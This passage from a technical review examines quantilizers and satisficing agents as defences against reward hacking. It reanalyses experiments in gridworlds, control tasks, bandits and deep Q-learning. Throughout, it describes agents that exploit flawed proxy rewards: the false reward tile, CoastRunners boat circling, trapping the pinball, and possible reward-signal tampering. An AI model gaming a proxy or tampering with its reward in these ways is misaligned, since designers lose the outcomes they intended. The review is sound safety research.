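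Everitt and colleagues do not explain this. They note only that the best value of δ varies with the number of goals, which cannot be true of the agent they define. In a shorter conference version, which has only the four-goal results, they say that different values of δ give similar results.

With two or four goals, the published averages are exactly what they would be if every run off the false tile earned 0.9 per step. With one goal, the runs off the false tile earned 0.7 per step. At δ = 0.2, 54 such runs at 0.7 give the reported average of 0.378, whereas 0.9 would have given 0.486. A value of 0.7 also reproduces the averages for the other two thresholds and the standard deviations. Perhaps the single goal tile was worth 0.7 in the program. An agent that spent a quarter of its time on empty tiles would also average 0.7, but it would have to do so in every run.

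A goal worth 0.7 would explain most of the result at δ = 0.8, because only the false tile would pass the threshold, but all 100 runs should then have ended there, and only 93 did. A goal worth 0.7 would not explain the result at δ = 0.5, because the goal would still pass and only about 50 runs should have ended on the false tile, but 81 did. The program may have compared δ with something other than the tile's reward, such as a value the agent had learned, but this is a guess. The experiment ran in Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning agents that runs in a web browser. Rerunning the one-goal case and recording which tiles pass the threshold would probably settle the question.

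Until then, the one-goal results are poor evidence about how to set δ. The other results cannot help either, because all three thresholds select the same tiles. Testing the choice of δ would require tiles with intermediate values, such as 0.3 and 0.6, so that each threshold produced a different list. The main comparison is more secure, because with two or four goals the quantilizer behaved as defined and got far more true reward than either learning agent at every threshold.

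### Why proxy reward did not penalize the quantilizer

With one goal, the quantilizer with δ = 0.8 had the highest proxy reward of any agent in the experiment, 0.979 compared with 0.923 for ε-greedy Q-learning. But it was on the false tile in 93 of its 100 runs. Among the three one-goal quantilizers, the higher the proxy reward, the lower the true reward.

Q-learning scored lower partly because it was still exploring after a million steps. It took a random action one time in ten, and some of those actions moved it off the false tile. If the experimenters had switched exploration off before measuring, an agent that had learned to stay on the false tile would have scored 1. The four-goal quantilizer, with an expected proxy reward of 0.92, would then have ranked below Q-learning, as quantilizers usually do on a return benchmark.

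That penalty is small only because a goal tile gives almost as much reward as the false one. If the four goals were worth 0.5 each, a quantilizer with δ = 0.5 would average a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.4, while a maximizer would get a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The proxy reward a quantilizer gives up therefore depends on how much more exploiting the flaw yields than behaving as intended. Everitt and colleagues point out that going in circles in the CoastRunners boat race scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a quantilizer would probably have to give up about 20% of the proxy reward to choose from a wide range of winning policies. They expect that the loss could be much larger if an agent can take control of its own reward signal, because tampering might yield far more reward than anything else the agent could do.

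## Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three control tasks

The gridworld quantilizer picked among 25 tiles after visiting them all. Most tasks have too many possible behaviours to try them all, so Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three standard control tasks. He compared them with maximizers and with agents that only imitated the players, and worked out when quantilizing should do better than either.

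### When quantilizing has the best guarantee

The true reward is again the sum of an explicit part U(a), which the agent knows, and an implicit part I(a), which it does not. If I could be anything, no strategy could promise a good result, so Carey assumes that the demonstrations are adequate up to a constant k:

average of I(a) over the demonstrations ≥ −k

A teacher may leave something important out of the reward only if they show it in their own behaviour. In the control tasks, an "action" is a whole policy, and U and I are totals over an episode.

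Suppose first that the explicit reward can overestimate the true reward but never underestimate it, so that I is at most 0. A q-quantilizer's expected true reward is then at least

expected explicit reward − k/q

The second term follows from a quantilizer's cap on probabilities, which limits growth in the expected hidden loss to a factor of 1/q. If I can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, because hidden gains on some demonstrated actions can offset larger hidden losses on others. In both cases, no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q.

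In the five-action example, the hidden loss of 10 on one action in five makes k equal to 2. The 0.4-quantilizer's guarantee is then 9 − 2/0.4 = 4, which equals its expected true return. The table shows the guarantee for hidden losses of 1, 10 and 40, which make k equal to 0.2, 2 and 8.

| q | Expected proxy return | Guarantee, k = 0.2 | Guarantee, k = 2 | Guarantee, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 | −2.4 |
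| 0.8 | 7 | 6.8 | 4.5 | −3 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 7.7 | 4.7 | −5.3 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 8.5 | 4 | −11 |
| 0.2 (maximizer) | 10 | 9 | 0 | −30 |

The maximizer has the best guarantee when the flaw is small, and the imitator does when it is large. Quantilizing has a better guarantee than imitating only if it raises the expected proxy return by more than k(1/q − 1), which is 99k for a 0.01-quantilizer. The essay *when to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing is worthwhile only if some actions are fairly common among people and also much better than average.

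The ranking changes if hidden losses are limited to c but hidden gains are unlimited. A maximizer then guarantees the highest explicit reward minus c, an imitator guarantees its average explicit reward minus k, and Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these. With k = 2 and c = 10, the maximizer in the example guarantees 0 and the imitator 3.6. The 0.4-quantilizer guarantees −1, because the two actions it uses could each have a hidden loss of 10 while hidden gains on the other three kept the demonstrations adequate. If c is 3, the maximizer has the best guarantee, 7, compared with 6 for the quantilizer.

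If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. A huge loss on the overused action and a huge gain on the underused one can cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the agent's results. According to the essay, this case best fits a fully general autonomous task, where actions can have far-reaching good or bad effects.

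### Three tasks with a misleading reward

Carey took three tasks from OpenAI Gym and gave the agents a different reward from the one used to judge them. The suffix "RR" stands for "robust reward".

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step | 901 |
| Hopper-RR | Average forward lean at the ankle | Steps survived plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
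| Video Pinball-RR | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

In Mountain Car-RR, the car should reach a flag on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. Reaching the flag ends the episode, so an agent rewarded for being far to the right can earn more reward by staying on the hill short of it.

Hopper-RR uses a simulated one-legged robot. In the human recordings, leaning forward correlates with good hopping, but an agent that optimizes only for leaning forward tips over. Carey and a student volunteer made the recordings in about four hours at the keyboard.

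In Video Pinball-RR, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Carey supposes the designer dislikes this trick and subtracts λ times the proportion of time the ball spends there. The penalty can only lower the score, so the implicit reward is never above 0. Only this task of the three gives a quantilizer a guarantee. In the other two, the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, and in theory only imitation is safe.

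### How Carey trained the agents

To build a q-quantilizer, Carey ranked the human episodes by proxy return, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to predict the player's action in each situation (behavioural cloning). The imitator was the same network trained on all the episodes, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1.

The maximizers were standard reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy, using SARSA in Mountain Car, PPO in Hopper and Rainbow in Pinball. Carey chose SARSA, a simple method that learns Q-values, because it performed well in Mountain Car when given the true reward. A deep Q-learning agent got stuck even with the true reward, so its failure on the proxy would have been hard to interpret.

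These quantilizers only approximate the ones in the theorems. Carey notes that they learn from a sample of human behaviour instead of the full distribution, and that the network may copy its sample badly. A small q also leaves very few episodes to learn from, as the top 1% is about 9 episodes in Mountain Car, 38 in Hopper and 4 in Pinball.

The Hopper agents also depart from the theory in how they choose actions. Players pushed each joint with a force of −1, 0 or +1, and the networks predicted a probability for each force. The agent applied the probability-weighted average of the forces instead of drawing one at random. If players pushed −1 half the time and +1 the other half, the agent would apply 0, which nobody had done. The cap on probabilities does not cover behaviour that is absent from the demonstrations.

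### Results

Carey trained each quantilizer five times, plotted the scores, and described the comparisons in words. All three maximizers got a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward in every task.

The quantilizers did much less well against the imitator than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer had a substantially higher true reward than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q were not much better. In Mountain Car and Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, which is true if the baselines are the maximizers but not if they include the imitator.

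The methods section gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear win over imitation came at a value far below the stated range. Given this discrepancy and only five runs per agent, the experiment would be worth repeating.

The proxy rewards help explain the pattern. In Hopper and Mountain Car, they rose as q fell, as they should in a working quantilizer. Forward lean and good hopping are correlated in the human data, so selecting for lean in Hopper also selected better episodes. In Mountain Car, the true reward did not rise with the proxy.

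In Pinball, the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q changed. Training on higher-scoring episodes did not reliably produce a higher-scoring agent, so the networks had probably not learned to quantilize. Pinball was the task with a guarantee, but the experiment therefore did little to test it. Even if the quantilizer scored below the imitator, that would not refute the guarantee, which sets a minimum for the quantilizer's performance rather than for its lead over the imitator.

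### Why imitation has to be a baseline

A maximizer with a badly wrong reward is easy to beat. Random choice beats it in the five-action example, and an agent that ignores the proxy and copies people usually will too. Carey's comparison with the maximizers therefore cannot show whether ranking the episodes by proxy reward was useful. The comparison with imitation tests this more directly, and it suggests that the ranking helped in Hopper but not in the other two tasks.

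In Pinball, the comparison with the maximizer also depends on the experimenter's choice of λ. Trapping the ball carries no penalty at λ = 0, but any agent that relies on it does badly if λ is high enough. The comparison with imitation depends less on λ if neither agent traps the ball often.

The 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper learned from about 38 episodes, while the imitator learned from 3,835. It would have been useful to also train an imitator on 38 episodes chosen at random, to separate the benefit of choosing good episodes from the harm of discarding the rest. In Pinball, the same comparison could show whether the quantilizers did worse because they had too little data.

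### Later experiments on staying close to a reference policy

Later researchers have mostly penalized agents for departing from a reference policy rather than having them sample from the top of a distribution. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. By this standard, an agent that beats an unrestricted maximizer counts as an improvement only if it also beats the reference policy.

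They compared two kinds of penalty. One applies when the agent's choice of actions in a given state differs from the reference policy's. The other applies when the agent's occupancy measure differs from the reference policy's. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action.

The difference matters because small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. This barely changes its choice of actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A quantilizer that limits each step separately, instead of the whole policy, has the same problem.

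Their preferred measure of departure, the χ² divergence, is closely related to a quantilizer's cap. It is computed by dividing the agent's frequency for each state and action by the reference policy's, averaging this ratio over the agent's own behaviour, and subtracting 1. A quantilizer over whole policies keeps every ratio at or below 1/q, so its divergence is at most 1/q − 1, or 1.5 for q = 0.4.

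Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward must improve on the reference policy's if

gain in proxy reward > √((1 − r²) × χ² divergence)

where the gain is in standard deviations and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. The proof also requires that the agent never does anything the reference policy never does. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers needs an upper limit on hidden gains, but this one does not, because a known positive correlation limits how gains and losses can be arranged.

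The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in three of the tasks, with χ² penalties at the best strength for each. Less negative values are better. In the traffic task, the agent controls a few cars among human drivers, and in the pandemic task it sets the level of lockdown.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of the proxy | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
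| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, the agent with a penalty on actions lost only an eighth as much as the maximizer, but it did slightly worse than the reference policy, as it did in the pandemic task. The agent with a penalty on occupancy improved on the reference policy in all three tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but it closed only 11% in the pandemic task.

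A robotics experiment comes closer to quantilizing because it samples from a fixed policy and then selects among the samples using a flawed score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator, for example by making the simulated arm respond too strongly to commands.

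Choosing the best of N candidates makes any movement at most N times as likely as it would be with a single candidate, so each decision has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The robot chose again after every five control steps, up to 40 times in an episode, so the cap for a whole episode was far looser.

Khattar and colleagues also tried a softer rule that favours high scores to a degree set by a number β. At β = 0 the rule ignores the scores, and at a very large β it always takes the top one. They ran 600 episodes for each setting and measured success as the share in which the robot completed its task without breaking a safety constraint.

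The fixed policy on its own succeeded in 43.8% of episodes. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, always taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidates raised this to 48.7%, and the softer rule with β = 16 raised it to 53.0%. When the arm responded too strongly, the figures were 47.8% for the top score and 52.2% for β = 8. Very soft selection lost most of the gain. An intermediate setting thus succeeded more often than either pure imitation or always taking the top score. In Carey's experiment, this happened only in Hopper.

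The evidence for a lead over the fixed policy is stronger than for a lead over the top-score rule. If the episodes are independent, the gain over the fixed policy (43.8% to 53.0%) is about 3.2 standard errors, and the gain over the top-score rule (48.7% to 53.0%) is about 1.5. With random errors in the predicted positions of objects, the rules hardly differed, at 44.5% for the top-score rule and 45.8% for the best soft setting.

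### Setting the limit without seeing the true reward

These experiments identify the best limit by comparing several, but someone using such an agent would have to choose one in advance. This is hard because, in Carey's guarantee, the best fraction q depends on k, which measures the part of human performance that the reward leaves out. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different defence against reward hacking, cites the difficulty of setting both q and the base distribution as a reason not to rely on quantilization.

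Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise the same objection to the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, who chose the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer could not measure that reward in practice. Liu and colleagues instead train an agent against the worst true reward that an assumed correlation with the proxy allows, and choose the correlation by the agent's worst-case score.

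They also found that agents trained with the earlier method visited states that the reference policy never reached, where the guarantee does not apply. The network that estimates how unusual the agent's behaviour is had received too few training updates. More thorough training greatly reduced these visits, so part of the problem was in the implementation.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) calculated, for each of four gridworlds, whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and a policy that hacks the reward. In one gridworld, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no strength produced this ranking in any of ten training runs with either of the two divergences they used.

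That test is demanding, because a penalty could still favour a policy that improves on the reference without being the best. But a reference policy can also be too poor to be worth staying close to. In three simulated robot tasks, Opryshko and colleagues trained an initial policy on data from random movements, and it performed far worse than an agent trained on the true reward. Their method doesn't tie the agent to the initial policy. Instead, it rejects training data that would push the agent towards behaviour it currently rates as worse, and the resulting agent performed nearly as well as the one trained on the true reward.

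## Satisficing in bandits and the choice of regret measure

The quantilizer experiments gave agents a flawed reward and evaluated them on a hidden one. Research on satisficers usually assumes the reward is correct and studies how quickly an agent can find a good enough option. Much of it uses the multi-armed bandit, a simple task named after slot machines. At each step, the agent pulls one of several arms, each with its own unknown average reward. It has to balance exploration (trying arms it knows little about) against exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

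### Regret and satisficing regret

Regret is the return an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μₜ is that of the arm pulled at step t, then over T pulls

regret = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, measure the loss from an aspiration level S instead, and count nothing when an arm meets the level:

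satisficing regret = max(S − μ₁, 0) + max(S − μ₂, 0) + … + max(S − μ_T, 0)

Suppose three arms pay 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on average, the level is 0.6, and the agent has 1,000 pulls.

| Behaviour | Expected return | Regret | Satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the best arm | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pulls the middle arm | 700 | 200 | 0 |
| Always pulls the worst arm | 400 | 500 | 200 |
| Pulls the best arm with probability 0.4, otherwise the worst | 600 | 300 | 120 |

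An agent that settles on the middle arm has done what its designer asked, but its regret is 200. Ordinary regret penalizes stopping there, just as a normalized score does. Satisficing regret removes that penalty, but it scores the best and middle arms both as 0, so it cannot distinguish an agent that stopped at "good enough" from one that went on to find the best arm.

A satisficer and a maximizer can differ while they are still searching. Standard maximizers such as UCB1 never stop checking the other arms, and the number of times they pull a bad arm grows with the logarithm of T, the total number of pulls. Their satisficing regret therefore keeps growing, but slowly, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand pulls and a million. This difference disappears if every arm meets the satisficing level, because exploration then adds no satisficing regret.

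For agents that choose at random, satisficing regret depends on whether the shortfall is calculated before or after averaging. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, calculate the shortfall of each pull and then average, which gives the 120 in the last row. Michel and colleagues' formal definition averages the reward of each pull before calculating the shortfall. The mixing agent averages exactly 0.6, so its satisficing regret by that definition is 0, even though it pulls the worst arm more than half the time. Michel and colleagues' proofs bound the stricter quantity, which calculates the shortfall first and is also the better one to report.

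### SAT-UCB

Michel and colleagues designed an algorithm called SAT-UCB to keep satisficing regret low. It relies on upper confidence bounds. An arm's bound is its observed average plus a margin that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. UCB1 always pulls the arm with the highest bound. SAT-UCB pulls every arm once and then applies three rules in order:

1. If any arm's observed average is at least S, pull one of those arms.
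2. Otherwise, if any arm's upper confidence bound is at least S, pick one of those arms at random.
3. Otherwise, pull the arm with the highest bound, as UCB1 does.

If the best arm is above the level, the satisficing regret never exceeds the sum, over all arms below the level, of

Δ + 2/Δ + 7Δ/(μ* − S)²

where Δ is the arm's distance below the level. In the three-arm example, only the worst arm counts, with Δ = 0.2 and μ* − S = 0.3. The limit is 0.2 + 10 + 15.6, or about 26, whether the agent has a thousand pulls or a billion.

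The first term is the regret from trying the arm once. The second covers pulls when the worst arm looks good by luck, which happens at most 50 times on average and adds 0.2 to the regret each time. The third covers pulls when the best arm looks bad by luck and the agent goes back to exploring. Both kinds of error quickly become less likely as the agent collects observations, because it compares each arm with a fixed level. UCB1 has no such level and has to keep comparing the arms with one another.

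The guarantee holds no matter how the agent chooses among the arms that look good enough. The limit would be the same even if the agent always took the one with the highest observed average, which would bring it close to a maximizer.

Michel and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The rewards had a standard deviation of 1, so a single pull gave little information about an arm. With S = 0.8, four arms were good enough. Over 100 runs, the satisficing regret of SAT-UCB levelled off, while that of UCB1 and three other algorithms kept growing. One of those three was also a satisficing algorithm, and it did worse than the maximizer it was adapted from.

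The experiment is informative because the proven limit of about 2,260 is loose here. An agent that pulled arms at random would need about 6,600 pulls to reach that much regret. In a harder setting, with the arms closer to the level and to each other, SAT-UCB's regret rose higher before levelling off. The variant SAT-UCB+, which skips the second rule, had the lowest satisficing regret in both settings, but Michel and colleagues could not prove that its regret stays constant.

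The guarantee also requires the arms' average rewards to stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if these averages change even once, at a time unknown to the agent, no algorithm can in general keep its satisficing regret constant. The best possible regret then grows with the logarithm of T. An agent that knew when the changes came could start again after each one. Constant regret is still possible if one arm always meets the level and no good arm ever becomes bad.

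Unlike Simon's satisficer, which stops at the first acceptable option, SAT-UCB tries all 20 arms before it applies the level. Michel and colleagues conclude that satisficing limits how much exploration the agent needs but, in the worst case, does not remove the need to explore every arm. Michel (2024) notes in a related internship report, *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent whose first arm is already good enough may not need to explore further. Stopping there would not lower satisficing regret if the other arms were also good enough. A tester could detect whether the agent stops by counting how many arms it tries and recording when it last switches.

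### Other definitions of "good enough"

Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure loss against a standard slightly below the best arm's mean reward, μ* − ε. In its simplest form, lenient regret equals satisficing regret with S = μ* − ε, so the standard moves with the best arm. With ε = 0.2 in the example, the middle arm just meets the standard. Adding a fourth arm with mean reward 1.0 raises the standard to 0.8, and 1,000 pulls of the middle arm then produce a regret of 100. With a fixed level of 0.6, they would still produce none. Lenient regret is therefore better suited to an agent that should be nearly optimal than to one that should stop at a set amount.

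Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2017), in *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, separate satisfaction from sufficiency. Satisfaction means that an arm's average reward meets the level. Sufficiency is about how sure the agent must be of this. If the parameter δ is 0.05, for example, the agent may stop exploring once it is 95% sure. The definition therefore includes when to stop, which is useful for testing, although the tester needs access to the agent's beliefs.

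Reverdy and colleagues also claimed that satisficing regret must grow with the logarithm of T when δ is 0. Michel and colleagues found that this claim contradicts their own result. The argument for the claim relied on a theorem about agents that must find all the arms above the level, but a satisficer needs to find only one.

### Risk-sensitive Satisficing

Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS) makes the level part of each arm's value:

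value = share of past pulls × (observed average − S)

The agent always pulls the arm with the highest value. Suppose it has pulled the middle arm 30 times and the other two 5 times each, and its observed averages are accurate. The table shows the values at three levels.

| Arm | Share of pulls | Value at S = 0.6 | Value at S = 0.8 | Value at S = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (0.9) | 0.125 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | −0.0125 |
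| Middle (0.7) | 0.75 | 0.075 | −0.075 | −0.225 |
| Worst (0.4) | 0.125 | −0.025 | −0.05 | −0.075 |

At an aspiration level of 0.6, the agent stays with the middle arm, even though the best arm has given higher rewards. Each pull raises the middle arm's share of pulls, which strengthens the agent's preference for it. At 0.8, the middle arm is no longer good enough, and the agent switches to the best arm. At 1.0, no arm is good enough. A shortfall counts for less when an arm has a small share of pulls, so the agent favors arms it has rarely tried.

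Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, prove that RS eventually pulls only arms above the level, as long as there is one. They also derive a limit on ordinary regret when the level is halfway between the best arm and the second-best. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, the limit is the sum, over all the other arms, of

(p₁ − pᵢ) × (1/2 + 4σᵢ²/(p₁ − p₂)²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a reward from the best and second-best arms, pᵢ is the chance of a reward from arm i, and σᵢ² is the larger of the variances of arm i and the best arm. In the three-arm example with a level of 0.8, the limit is about 17 for any number of pulls. The regret of a maximizer with no prior information grows without limit.

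Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge that their proof uses approximations, such as treating the agent's pulls as independent, so they checked the limit in simulations. Regret stayed below it with two arms and with ten. With reward probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, RS chose the better arm in nearly every run after a million pulls.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also compared RS with three other algorithms on 100 arms, averaging over 1,000 simulations. RS found the best arm fastest and had the lowest regret. A plain satisficer, which picks at random until some arm's observed average exceeds the level, built up regret quickly because only one arm in 100 was good enough. RS was given a level that separated the best arm from all the others, while UCB1-Tuned, one of the maximizers, had no information about the arms. They call knowing this level a type of "cheating", and add that the third algorithm,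 εₙ-greedy, also needs to know the gap between the top two arms.

### A test in which only the best arm is good enough

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, 2026) compared RS with SAT-UCB+ and with Thompson Sampling, a strong maximizer that picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the rewards so far. They used eight arms with reward chances drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulations. They set the level either halfway between the reward chances of the top two arms or at 1.0, the highest possible reward.

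With the halfway level, RS and Softsatisficing both had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. Softsatisficing is a version of RS that chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the level. Shinriki and colleagues plot the regret of Thompson Sampling as a baseline but do not state how RS ranks against it. They say their main aim is to explain how a goal affects choice, not to show that one method is superior.

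The lead over SAT-UCB+ may be partly due to its wide confidence margins, which Michel and colleagues had used for rewards with a standard deviation of 1. Rewards of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so margins half as wide would have been enough. Michel halved the margin for UCB1 in his own experiments with such rewards. The comparison is worth repeating with narrower margins for SAT-UCB+.

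Shinriki and colleagues chose ordinary regret over satisficing regret because they wanted a common scale for satisficers and maximizers. They also argue that the two measures give much the same comparison when the level is too high. This second argument is correct. If no arm reaches the level, every pull falls short by S − μ* plus its ordinary regret, so

satisficing regret = regret + T × (S − μ*)

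The added amount is the same for every agent, so it cannot change the ranking. But the measures can rank agents differently when several arms reach the level, as the next table shows for the three-arm example.

| Arm pulled 1,000 times | Regret | Satisficing regret, S = 0.6 | S = 0.8 | S = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Middle | 200 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Worst | 500 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

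Both measures put the arms in the same order at levels of 0.8 and 1.0. They rank the middle arm differently only at 0.6. The experiment used one level that only the best arm met and another that no arm could exceed, so it left out the case where the choice of measure matters most.

The halfway level also changes what the experiment tests. With eight random arms, the best gives a reward of about 0.89 on average and the second-best about 0.78, so the level is typically around 0.83. Since only the best arm meets it, an agent cannot satisfice without optimizing, as Shinriki and colleagues note. Regret therefore measures how fast the agent finds the best arm when it has a useful hint, but not whether it would stop at a lesser arm that was good enough. A level of 0.5 would test this, because about four of the eight arms would meet it.

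Ordinary regret would be useful in such a test if researchers reported it next to satisficing regret. An agent that has settled on the middle arm at a level of 0.6 adds 0.2 of ordinary regret on every pull, while its satisficing regret stays flat. Both stay flat for an agent that has settled on the best arm. A satisficer might also land on the best arm by chance, so the tester would need many runs.

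There is a case for leaving ordinary regret out of the final score, though. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, point out that many tasks have plenty of good solutions and no clear best one. In such tasks, penalizing an agent for missing the best solution measures a difference that hardly matters.

### When no arm reaches the level

Satisficing algorithms differ in what they do when the level is unreachable. SAT-UCB is designed to become a maximizer. Once every upper confidence bound is below the level, it follows UCB1, and its ordinary regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Michel and colleagues tested this on the same 20 arms with S = 1. SAT-UCB did slightly worse than UCB1 at first, because it explored more at random, and later caught up. SAT-UCB+ did much better than UCB1 early on and then matched it. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation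 via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) applies a similar design to radio transmission and proves that regret grows nearly as slowly as a maximizer's when the target is unreachable.

RS keeps exploring instead. When an arm is below the level, pulling it raises its share and so lowers its value, which makes the other arms more attractive. The shares move towards a point where all arms have the same value, so each arm's share is inversely proportional to its shortfall. In the three-arm example with a level of 1.0, the shortfalls are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the shares become 67%, 22% and 11%. The agent keeps losing an average of 0.1 per pull compared with always pulling the best arm.

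In the experiment with eight arms and a level of 1.0, regret grew linearly for both RS and Softsatisficing and was almost identical. The results match because Softsatisficing picks each arm with a probability inversely proportional to its shortfall, which gives the same shares of pulls that RS settles into.

Shinriki and colleagues also tried a version of RS that lowers an unreachable level as evidence accumulates. For each arm other than the one with the highest observed average, it calculates how strongly the rewards contradict the idea that this arm is better. It then sets the level just far enough above the highest observed average that the agent keeps considering arms that could plausibly be better. In the three-arm example, if the observed averages are accurate and the agent has pulled the middle and worst arms ten times each, the level drops from 1.0 to about 0.955. After thirty pulls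 each, it is about 0.902.

With this adjustment, RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ even when the starting level was 1.0. But the adjusted level is always above the highest observed average, so the agent is never satisfied and increasingly concentrates on the best arm. Like SAT-UCB, RS deals with an unreachable level by behaving more like a maximizer. This scores well on ordinary regret, but a designer who wanted the agent to give up or ask for help would need a different measure.

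### From bandits to deep reinforcement learning

Satisficing regret does not carry over directly to tasks with many steps. Michel notes that a policy can have a good enough average reward while some of its actions fall below the level. Suppose a policy earns 0.4 and 1.0 on alternate steps. Its average of 0.7 meets a level of 0.6, but its shortfalls add up to a satisficing regret of 100 over 1,000 steps. Michel considered comparing the level with the average reward over fixed intervals, but the choice of interval is arbitrary. He instead counted the steps on which an agent follows a policy whose average reward is too low, and concluded that a proper measure of satisficing is hard to define.

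Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, avoided this problem by scoring their agent on return. They extended RS to a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. The designer sets one target return for the whole episode, and the agent derives a level for each state:

level = β × target + (1 − β) × highest Q-value in the state

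The weight β is the fraction by which the agent's average return over the last 100 episodes falls short of the target. An agent that averages 156 with a target of 195 has β = 0.2. A high β makes the agent explore more. Once the agent reaches its target, β is 0 and exploration declines.

Tsuboya and colleagues tested this agent, called RS², on two tasks and averaged the results over 100 simulations. In CartPole, where the highest possible return was 200, the target was the usual threshold of 195. In Pyramid, a branching maze where only one of the 49 end points gives a reward, the target was 1. The baselines were an ordinary DQN and a DQN with an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states.

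RS² had higher returns than both baselines in CartPole, especially early in training. In Pyramid it did well whether the reward was easy or hard to reach, and it beat both baselines in the hard case. Its average return was about 0.8 after 100,000 episodes, while the DQN with the extra reward took about 200,000 to reach a similar level. RS² also visited the states near the reward less often after that point, which suggests that it explored less as it approached its target.

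These results support the claim that a target can guide exploration. It is less clear how much of the CartPole lead comes from the target, because the baselines started with entirely random actions and reduced them gradually, on a fixed schedule, until the end of training. A DQN that cut its random actions sooner might have narrowed the gap. *Adaptive, Satisficing Exploration* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, also uses satisficing to learn, treating good-enough policies as steps towards an optimal one, and measures the result by regret.

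The experiments provide little evidence about whether RS² would stop at a good enough return. The CartPole target was 97.5% of the maximum, so there was almost no room to exceed it. In Pyramid, the average of 0.8 was still below the target.

The design also gives a reason to expect that RS² would keep pursuing return after meeting its target. When the agent meets the target, the level in each state becomes the highest Q-value there. Only the action with that value meets the level, so the agent stops exploring and favours that action, as a maximizer would.

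A CartPole target of 100 would test this directly. Under the published rule, once the average passed 100, the agent would favour the action it expected to keep the pole up longest, and its return would probably keep rising towards 200. The extra 100 points would count as an improvement on a return benchmark, although the designer had asked for only half the maximum.

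## Deep Q-learning agents told to reach an exact return

Tsuboya and colleagues recommend their agent for tasks such as power control and inventory management, where the priority is keeping supply above a threshold. Overshooting the target does no harm in those tasks, but it is an error for an aspiration-based agent. In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (2023), Dumas tried to turn a DQN into an agent whose expected return exactly equals a given target, ℵ. Dumas did the work as an intern at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, supervised by Jobst Heitzig. Dumas chose an exact target because Simon's definition would count a maximizer as a satisficer, and because some earlier satisficing algorithms had used an aspiration level only as a means of maximizing reward.

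### Aiming between the worst and the best action

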